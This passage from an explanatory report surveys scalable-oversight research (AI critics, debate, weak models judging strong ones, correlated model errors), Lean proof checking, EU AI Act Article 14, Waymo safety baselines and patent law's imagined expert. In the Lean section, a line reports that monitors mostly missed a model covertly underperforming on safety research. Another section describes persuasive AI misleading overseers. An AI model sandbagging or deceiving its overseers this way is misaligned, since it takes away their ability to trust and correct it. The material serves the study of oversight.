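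In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with a chatbot that is primitive by today's standards, using answer keys in place of experts. In one task, people answered specialised exam questions. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which was too little time to read all of it.

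| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, which human–AI teams usually fail to do when the AI is the stronger partner. They did this by checking the model's claims. Some asked it to quote the passage containing the answer, then looked for the quote in the story. Others restarted the conversation for each answer option and asked whether that option was true, to see if the model contradicted itself.

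Participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task, who had scored far higher alone than the others and beaten the model's best result. This kept the model "sandwiched", but it removed the people whom assistance was least likely to help. People working alone could not search the web, so they had fewer tools than people in most unaided baselines.

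The method also produced confident mistakes. Answers to which the combined vote gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% of the time on the story questions. An overseer who checked only answers with lower confidence would have missed these errors.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in a piece of work and describes them to a person. Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. In one example, a summary wrongly placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique identified the setting as a video game. A reader could confirm this from the word "Minecraft" near the end of the story. People with such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In summaries that other people had deliberately written to mislead, those with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

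Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This is encouraging because it suggests that critics can improve along with the systems they check. But the models still seemed able to recognise some bad summaries without being able to say what was wrong with them, and an unexplained warning is of little use to an overseer who can't judge the work unaided.

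*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and human reviewers of computer code. OpenAI's contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did.

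When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer imaginary or trivial ones. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own. This resembles the 80% case in the example, where the person catches nothing more, but here the person helped by removing false alarms, which can keep developers from changing code that already works.

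CriticGPT also found faults that earlier checks had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

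Planting bugs lets researchers calculate a catch rate, but natural bugs may be easier or harder to find. The code in these tests was also short, whereas a serious bug in a large program may involve many files. An overseer who catches 80% of planted bugs might therefore catch a much smaller share of real ones.

### Is it better to hear two AIs argue?

A critic can be wrong, and the overseer may not be able to tell. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped each AI would expose the other's errors, and that the truth would be easier to defend than a lie.

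*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story. A simple program marked which quotes were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

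| Share of right answers | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Readers who have the whole story score 89% or more, and people judging with the help of debate did almost as well. In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, but making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it. However, Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, so the human judges were not a random sample.

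These judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could show them the relevant part of it. People overseeing a more capable system may have the same information as the system and still be unable to follow its reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same benefit on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. On tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, judges were clearly more accurate with debate than without help. On the other tasks, debate made little or no difference compared with no help.

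Some of the experiments by Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a real system would. A judge with a single adviser agreed equally often whether the adviser's answer was right or wrong. With debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. That is usually a good trade for an overseer whose job is to catch errors. Human judges might do better than the models used as judges here, which Kenton and colleagues suspected had little practice at judging debates.

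But most people now consult one AI at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. The adviser in the experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time. A good chatbot is wrong much less often, so people should be right more often in ordinary use, but they may be no better at noticing its errors.

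*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that an overseer's own knowledge is an important protection against false arguments from AI. When people had little confidence in their first answer, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. False arguments worked less well on people who were already confident in the truth. But people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of first answers were both confident and correct.

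### Stronger systems and shared errors

Assistance would be enough if assistants improved as fast as the systems they help to check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one in four simple games. It measured the gap in general ability between the two in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings. A chess player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much.

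At a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time at judging debates, 13.5% at identifying a hidden opponent, 10.0% at dealing with faults planted in code and 9.4% in a simulated monitoring exercise. A debate judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so the debate result is barely better than guessing. These estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one, and success rates fall as the gap grows.

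No people took part, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The figures come from trends fitted to models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to how often any particular arrangement would succeed today. They still show that adding an AI overseer, or even a chain of them, does not guarantee adequate oversight. A developer would have to measure how well the overseer does against the system it will check.

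The other danger is that the assistant makes the same mistakes as the system. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 language models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Two accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right, so the researchers had to subtract the agreement expected by chance. A simple version of their measure is

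similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time. By chance, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independent errors and identical ones. The full measure also considers whether two models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

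Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% to 41%, so an overseer relying on that judge would have trusted the less accurate model.

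Consulting several assistants helps less if their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the greatest overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. On this scale, 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together.

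Suppose two assistants each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have correlation r. The share that both miss is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

Suppose two assistants each catch 80% of the flaws in a piece of work. If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss the same flaw 4% of the time, so adding the second assistant raises the share caught to 96%. With r = 0.2, which is typical of people, they catch about 93% together, and with r = 0.77 they catch only about 84%. Errors in forecasting may be more alike than errors in checking work, partly because surprising events mislead every forecaster. But a developer who adds a second model and assumes its errors are independent of the first's could greatly overestimate how much it helps.

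A human overseer could therefore be valuable even with a lower catch rate than a second AI. In the example, the person catches only 60% of faults, but if their misses are independent of the assistant's, adding them raises the share caught from 80% to 92%. Adding a second 80% assistant, whose misses correlate with the first's at r = 0.77, raises it to only 84%. Experiments are needed to measure how much people's errors differ from an AI's.

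### Combining people with GPT-5-mini

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* is one of the broadest recent tests of whether people can add something to a stronger model's judgement. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialised knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and over 420 people recruited online answered them. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

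The main comparison left out one source of 300 questions because the model got 98% of the test questions from that source right. Of the remaining 1,586 questions, 40% were used to set rules for combining human and AI answers, and the other 952 were used to test those rules.

| Questions | Number | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to be found by searching | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
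| Long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Deception (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Deception (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Deception (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The model scored 19 points higher than a majority vote of up to three people and 25 points higher than the average individual. People led on only one set, by one question. The best rules for combining their answers used the human answer only when the model was unsure and people seemed more reliable. These rules scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, above the model alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true benefit could be zero.

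People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 78%, but the rules achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. The main difficulty was telling when the model was wrong, because its confidence was a poor guide. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

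The researchers also tried helping people with the questions where the model was least confident, 122 of which were in the test. In one method, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People often fixed on the model's first suggestion even when its second was correct.

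In the other method, the model divided each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long stories and 10 points on searchable facts, but lowered it by about 42 points on the hard science questions. On the deception questions, the method scored zero. For example, when the question was whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model wrote smaller questions about the gardening advice, and nobody was asked about the AI's behavior.

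That failure would be easy to fix with better instructions. People and the model also seemed to catch different things. In the deception tests, people spotted social manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at technical threats. An oversight system could send each kind of case to whoever is better at it, without relying on the model to detect its own errors.

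### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most reliable form of assisted oversight, and the assistant doesn't have to be an AI. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs that a computer checks line by line. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result.

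In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently. The kernel applies fixed rules, so a more persuasive AI can't get it to accept a bad step, and it doesn't miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. It catches effectively 100% of invalid steps, however capable the model becomes.

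The person still has to check that the code states the right theorem. If a mathematician asks for a result about all whole numbers and the code states it only for even ones, Lean will accept a valid proof of the weaker result. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it, so the translation itself needs checking. But the statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands. So a mathematician who could never have found the proof, or even followed all of it, can still oversee the result.

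OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows the value of checking proofs by computer. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code, which leaves about 400 for people to check in other ways. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three in less than 24 hours because of a mistaken sign, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. A reader can easily overlook this kind of error, but Lean would reject a proof step that contained it. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the papers that nobody has checked formally.

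Few other kinds of work have such a precise standard. Programmers can sometimes write down exactly what a program must do and prove that it does so, but nobody can formally define good medical advice or a well-chosen experiment. Oversight succeeded in mathematics, but OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed cases in which a model quietly did worse work than it could have. An overseer needs a good idea of what the model could have done to notice such cases, because work can fall well short without having obvious faults.

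### What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies whether the overseer must be able to do any of this without AI.

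Article 14 does not rule out assistance. It says the design should include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" and mentions tools for interpreting the system's output. An engineer who inspects metal parts with an X-ray machine can't see the cracks unaided, but we still say the engineer inspects the parts. We trust the inspection because someone has tested the machine on parts with known cracks. An AI assistant should likewise have to be tested on systems with known faults before we trust oversight that relies on it.

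A harder case is a person who can neither find faults nor confirm the ones the assistant reports. They can still press a stop button, which satisfies part of Article 14, but they can't judge for themselves when to press it. If they just follow the assistant, the assistant is doing the overseeing. The word "effectively" is a good reason to read the law as requiring more than the power to intervene. On that reading, a developer should test the person and the assistant together on cases with known faults, including some the assistant misses, to show that they catch enough serious errors.

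Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That warning applies to the people who followed GPT-5-mini's wrong suggestions, but the doctors in the kidney trial mostly made the opposite mistake of relying too little. An assisted overseer can make both mistakes at once, by trusting the system too much and the assistant's correct flags too little. A general warning about trusting AI might reduce the first mistake but increase the second, so training should let overseers practise on real examples and see how often the system and the assistant are each right.

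Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them, working alone, would catch 60% of false matches. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If both instead follow the same AI assistant, which catches 80%, together they catch 80%, no more than one of them would. They could use different assistants, but models tend to share errors, so it would be safer for at least one person to judge the match before seeing any AI's assessment.

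## What happened when road safety and patent law faced the same choice?

In road safety, researchers compared driverless cars with two groups of human-driven vehicles, and the driverless cars did far better than both. In patent law, officials asked the public whether the imagined expert used as the baseline should have AI. So far, the US Patent Office has kept AI out of that baseline.

### Driverless taxis and two groups of human drivers

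Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, studied their safety with the insurer Swiss Re. The study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin (Waymo, 2024). The human baselines came from Swiss Re's records of over 500,000 insurance claims and more than 200 billion miles of driving. The researchers used liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible for a crash, as a stand-in for crashes the driver caused.

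*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports how Waymo's vehicles compared with two baselines. They had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, which have driver assistance such as automatic braking.

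These percentages also show how the two human groups compare with each other. If all human-driven vehicles had 100 claims over some distance, the others would have had about this many:

| Type of claim | All human-driven vehicles | Latest generation, with driver assistance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 100 | 86 | 12 |
| Bodily injury | 100 | 80 | 8 |

The middle column is calculated from Waymo's claims and the published percentages. If Waymo's 12 claims are 86% fewer than the latest generation had, that generation had 12 / 0.14, or about 86. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figures could be from 79 to 93 for property damage and 71 to 89 for bodily injury.

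A Waymo taxi is fairly new as well as driverless, so comparing it with all vehicles mixes two effects. The second baseline, recent human-driven cars, helps separate them. Of the 88 property-damage claims that Waymo avoids, a recent human-driven car would also avoid about 14. The other 74 are a better estimate of the effect of going driverless.

The 14 claims don't show how much driver assistance helps. Newer cars may also have better brakes, and the people who buy them may drive more carefully or live in quieter places. Some drivers switch the assistance off. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar drivers in similar cars, with and without it.

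Waymo's taxis differ from both human groups in other ways. The company maintains them and decides where and when they drive, whereas people also drive poorly maintained cars and go to places Waymo doesn't serve. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences. An earlier comparison, over 7.1 million Waymo miles, used police reports and corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. It found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Police reports also cover crashes that the other driver caused, which may be one reason the reductions are smaller.

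Professional drivers are another possible baseline, because a passenger who can't get a driverless taxi may well take an ordinary one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with people driving for Uber and similar services. Over about a million miles, Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than those drivers. They also had a lower rate than self-driving cars with a human safety driver, which crashed about as often as cars driven by people. A self-driving car with a safety driver is a human–AI team, but the figures for these cars include other companies' cars as well as Waymo's, so we can't tell from them whether a safety driver would have made Waymo's cars safer.

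Waymo's taxis had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. The Swiss Re study covers 25.3 million miles, about an eighth of the February total. Human-driven cars have changed too, and there are now newer cars than those a 2024 study counted as the latest generation. Anyone who quotes the 86% should therefore give the date of the comparison.

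### Licensing a service or replacing a fleet

Waymo's lead is so large that the choice between these baselines hardly matters for its taxis, but it would matter for a weaker system. Suppose that over the same distance, a driverless car has 90 property-damage claims, all human-driven vehicles have 100, and the latest human-driven ones have 86. The driverless car is safer than the average human-driven car but more dangerous than a new one with driver assistance.

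A city deciding whether to license this car as a taxi should ask how people would travel without it. If they would use the existing mix of cars, the average vehicle is the right baseline. The service would then reduce claims from 100 to 90, and refusing it because new cars do better would mean missing that reduction. If the service would mainly replace ordinary taxis, the city should compare the car's claims with those of taxi drivers.

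A taxi company replacing worn-out cars faces a different choice, because it has to buy new cars anyway. It could have 86 claims with human drivers and driver assistance, or 90 with the driverless system. Comparing the driverless system with all vehicles would make it look like an improvement, even though it is the worse choice. The company should compare it with the latest generation of human-driven cars and update that baseline whenever it buys cars.

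Using the wrong baseline harms different people in each case. If the city requires the driverless car to beat the newest models, the operator loses business and other people suffer crashes that the service would have prevented. If the taxi company compares the driverless car with the average car, the company may save on drivers' wages while people on the road suffer four more crashes that lead to claims.

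### The imagined expert in patent law

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. To qualify in the United States, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means the field. Courts assume this imaginary person knows all the relevant published work but thinks conventionally and doesn't set out to innovate. The legal scholar Mandel describes this person as a baseline for measuring how innovative an invention is.

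In an early case, the Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood, because a skilled mechanic could have made the change. The imagined expert that courts now use to judge whether an invention is obvious is based on that mechanic. The more capable courts assume the expert to be, the more inventions they find obvious and the fewer patents they uphold.

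Companies therefore argue over how skilled the expert is. When Mobil sued Amoco over patents on materials used in oil refining, Mobil's witness said the expert would have a bachelor's degree and two to three years of experience. Amoco, which wanted the patents struck down, argued for a doctorate and several years of experience. The court decided on at least a master's degree, or its equivalent, and two or three years of experience.

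American patent law also sets a date for the baseline. Under the current statute, an invention must not have been obvious before the applicant filed for the patent. An invention filed in 2016 is therefore judged by what an expert knew then, even if an expert in 2026 knows more.

### Should the expert have AI?

In *Everything Is Obvious*, the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that patent law's imagined expert should have AI once researchers in the field routinely use it, because the expert is meant to represent the average worker. If that worker can get a new design from a machine, such designs are no longer exceptional, but an expert without the machine might still find them inventive. Companies could then patent routine work, which would limit competition without much benefit, because the inventions would have appeared anyway.

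Abbott proposes to make the change in stages. Courts already consider five factors when they decide how skilled the imagined expert is, including workers' education and the sophistication of the technology. Abbott would add a sixth, "technologies used by active workers". In fields where machines have become the standard way to invent, the machine would then replace the imagined expert. Applicants would have to disclose when a machine had done an inventor's work, so the Patent Office could tell which fields had reached that point.

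An examiner might then ask whether the standard machine could reproduce the invention from public information in, say, a day. Abbott thinks this could be more consistent than asking what an imaginary person would find obvious. If a field has two leading machines, Abbott prefers to refuse a patent only when the invention would be obvious to both. The owner of the better machine could then patent what the other machine could not produce.

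Abbott expects the same result whether the expert is a person using a machine or the machine alone, because either could invent. But people using an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the hypothetical scores from the first section measure how difficult an invention each can produce: 50 for the expert without AI, 64 for the expert with AI, and 70 for the AI alone. Three inventors then apply for patents.

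| Invention | Baseline of 50 (no AI) | Baseline of 64 (expert with AI) | Baseline of 70 (AI alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 60, from an inventor without AI | Patentable | Obvious | Obvious |
| Difficulty 67, from a small firm with ordinary AI | Patentable | Patentable | Obvious |
| Difficulty 75, from a company with a better AI | Patentable | Patentable | Patentable |

The inventor without AI loses the patent under either of the new baselines. Working unaided, perhaps for years, doesn't help their case, because courts judge an invention against the imagined expert, not the real inventor's abilities. An assisted baseline therefore makes patents harder to get for everyone who applies. It does the least harm to companies with better AI or private data, and Abbott accepts that inventive machines may concentrate wealth in large corporations.

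Perritt (2026) warns in *Flash of Inspiration* that if the expert has AI, every invention might become obvious and the patent system could collapse. To prevent this, Perritt would distinguish careful experimentation from sudden insight. AI can experiment endlessly and predict the results of combining known parts, but Perritt thinks it cannot have flashes of insight, so inventions that come from them would still deserve patents.

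That premise looks weak now that AI models have solved open problems in mathematics. Perritt's distinction also resembles the "flash of genius" test, which the Supreme Court adopted in the mid-20th century and Congress abandoned in 1952. Critics had found it vague and objected to judging an inventor's state of mind. Perritt could reply that the test is whether systematic work would predictably have led to the invention, but examiners would then have to find out what AI can produce, which is close to Abbott's test.

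A more practical objection is that patents pay for work done after the invention. The drug industry puts the cost of getting a new drug approved at about $2.2 billion, mostly for clinical trials. If AI made a promising molecule obvious, the company could not patent it and might not pay to test it. Abbott answers that governments can reward testing in other ways. In the United States, for example, makers of new biological drugs already get 12 years of protection from direct copies, even without a patent. This is a good answer for drugs, but an industry without such protection would need new laws.

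### What the Patent Office asked, and what it has done since

In April 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office published its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*. The Office took no position. It asked the public whether the "person" must be human, how the Office should decide which AI tools are in common use, and whether it should assume that the "person" uses them.

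The notice also summarised comments from earlier consultations. Some people had argued that AI could not affect the standard because a machine is not a person. This is a poor argument against assuming that the expert uses AI, since a tool doesn't have to be a person. Others pointed out that AI had not spread to every field, which is a good reason to decide field by field. AUTM, which represents university offices that license inventions, said that using AI should not make an invention more likely to be obvious. Groups representing car makers and technology companies wanted the Office to treat AI's contributions as obvious, or at least to presume that they are. Each side's position fits its interests, since universities earn money from licensing patents and manufacturers often have to pay to use other people's.

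One question was how to deal with the date of an AI's training data. Suppose a company filed an application in 2023 and an examiner asks a 2026 model whether the invention was obvious. The model may have learned about the invention from the published application or from later products. The examiner would need a model from 2023 and would have to know whether people in the field were using it then.

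A patent must also describe the invention in enough detail for the same imagined expert to make and use it. If the expert has AI, applicants might be able to leave out steps that AI could fill in. Assuming the expert has AI could therefore make patents harder to obtain but also less informative, especially for readers without AI.

The Office's main guidance since then has covered who counts as an inventor, which is a different issue. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), a 2022 appeals court ruling that inventors must be human is still binding, and in November 2025 the Office withdrew its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* treats AI systems as tools that human inventors use. AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, notes that the guidance sets no standard for inventiveness.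 AIPPI thinks the expert should use AI only where people would expect the average person in the field to use it.

Officials have said more about the Office's own AI tools for examiners. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that these tools apply the conventional standard, under which the expert does not have a wide-ranging AI tool. The Office is watching court decisions on the question.

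For now, inventors may use AI, but the Office does not assume that the expert does. In the example, an ordinary researcher with AI can reach 64, and the Office compares the result with 50. Abbott worries about this gap. Examiners who use AI may narrow it somewhat by finding old publications they would otherwise have missed. This enforces the existing standard more fully without changing it, because the expert was always supposed to know those publications.

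### Where the comparison with dangerous AI breaks down

Both fields support using a baseline with a stated date, as some developers do when they compare a model with the tools of 2021. But copying either field's rules could make thresholds for dangerous AI much too weak.

A driverless taxi usually replaces a trip that someone would otherwise have driven, so if it crashes less often than that driver would, there are fewer crashes. A model that helps people make weapons doesn't replace an existing danger in the same way. The realistic alternatives to it include rival models, so comparing it with those alternatives can help a developer choose safeguards but can't show whether the model is dangerous.

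Waymo's researchers could also count insurance claims over millions of miles. AI developers can't wait for enough catastrophes to measure a model's risk, so they have to rely on trials of people doing related but safer tasks. Average rates of past catastrophes would be less useful for AI even if they existed, because attackers look for situations where safeguards fail, whereas few drivers are trying to crash.

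Patent law has a good reason to let its baseline rise, because the public no longer needs to reward an invention with a patent once most workers can produce it easily. But a dangerous task, such as building a weapon, becomes a greater threat when most people can do it. Developers therefore shouldn't update their baseline for each release the way patent examiners do for each application.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in patent law. A court can cancel a patent that the Office should have refused, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. And when Mobil asked for a low standard, Amoco had the money and the motive to argue for a higher one. People usually don't know in advance whether a dangerous model will harm them, so a developer that chooses a lenient baseline may face no such opponent.
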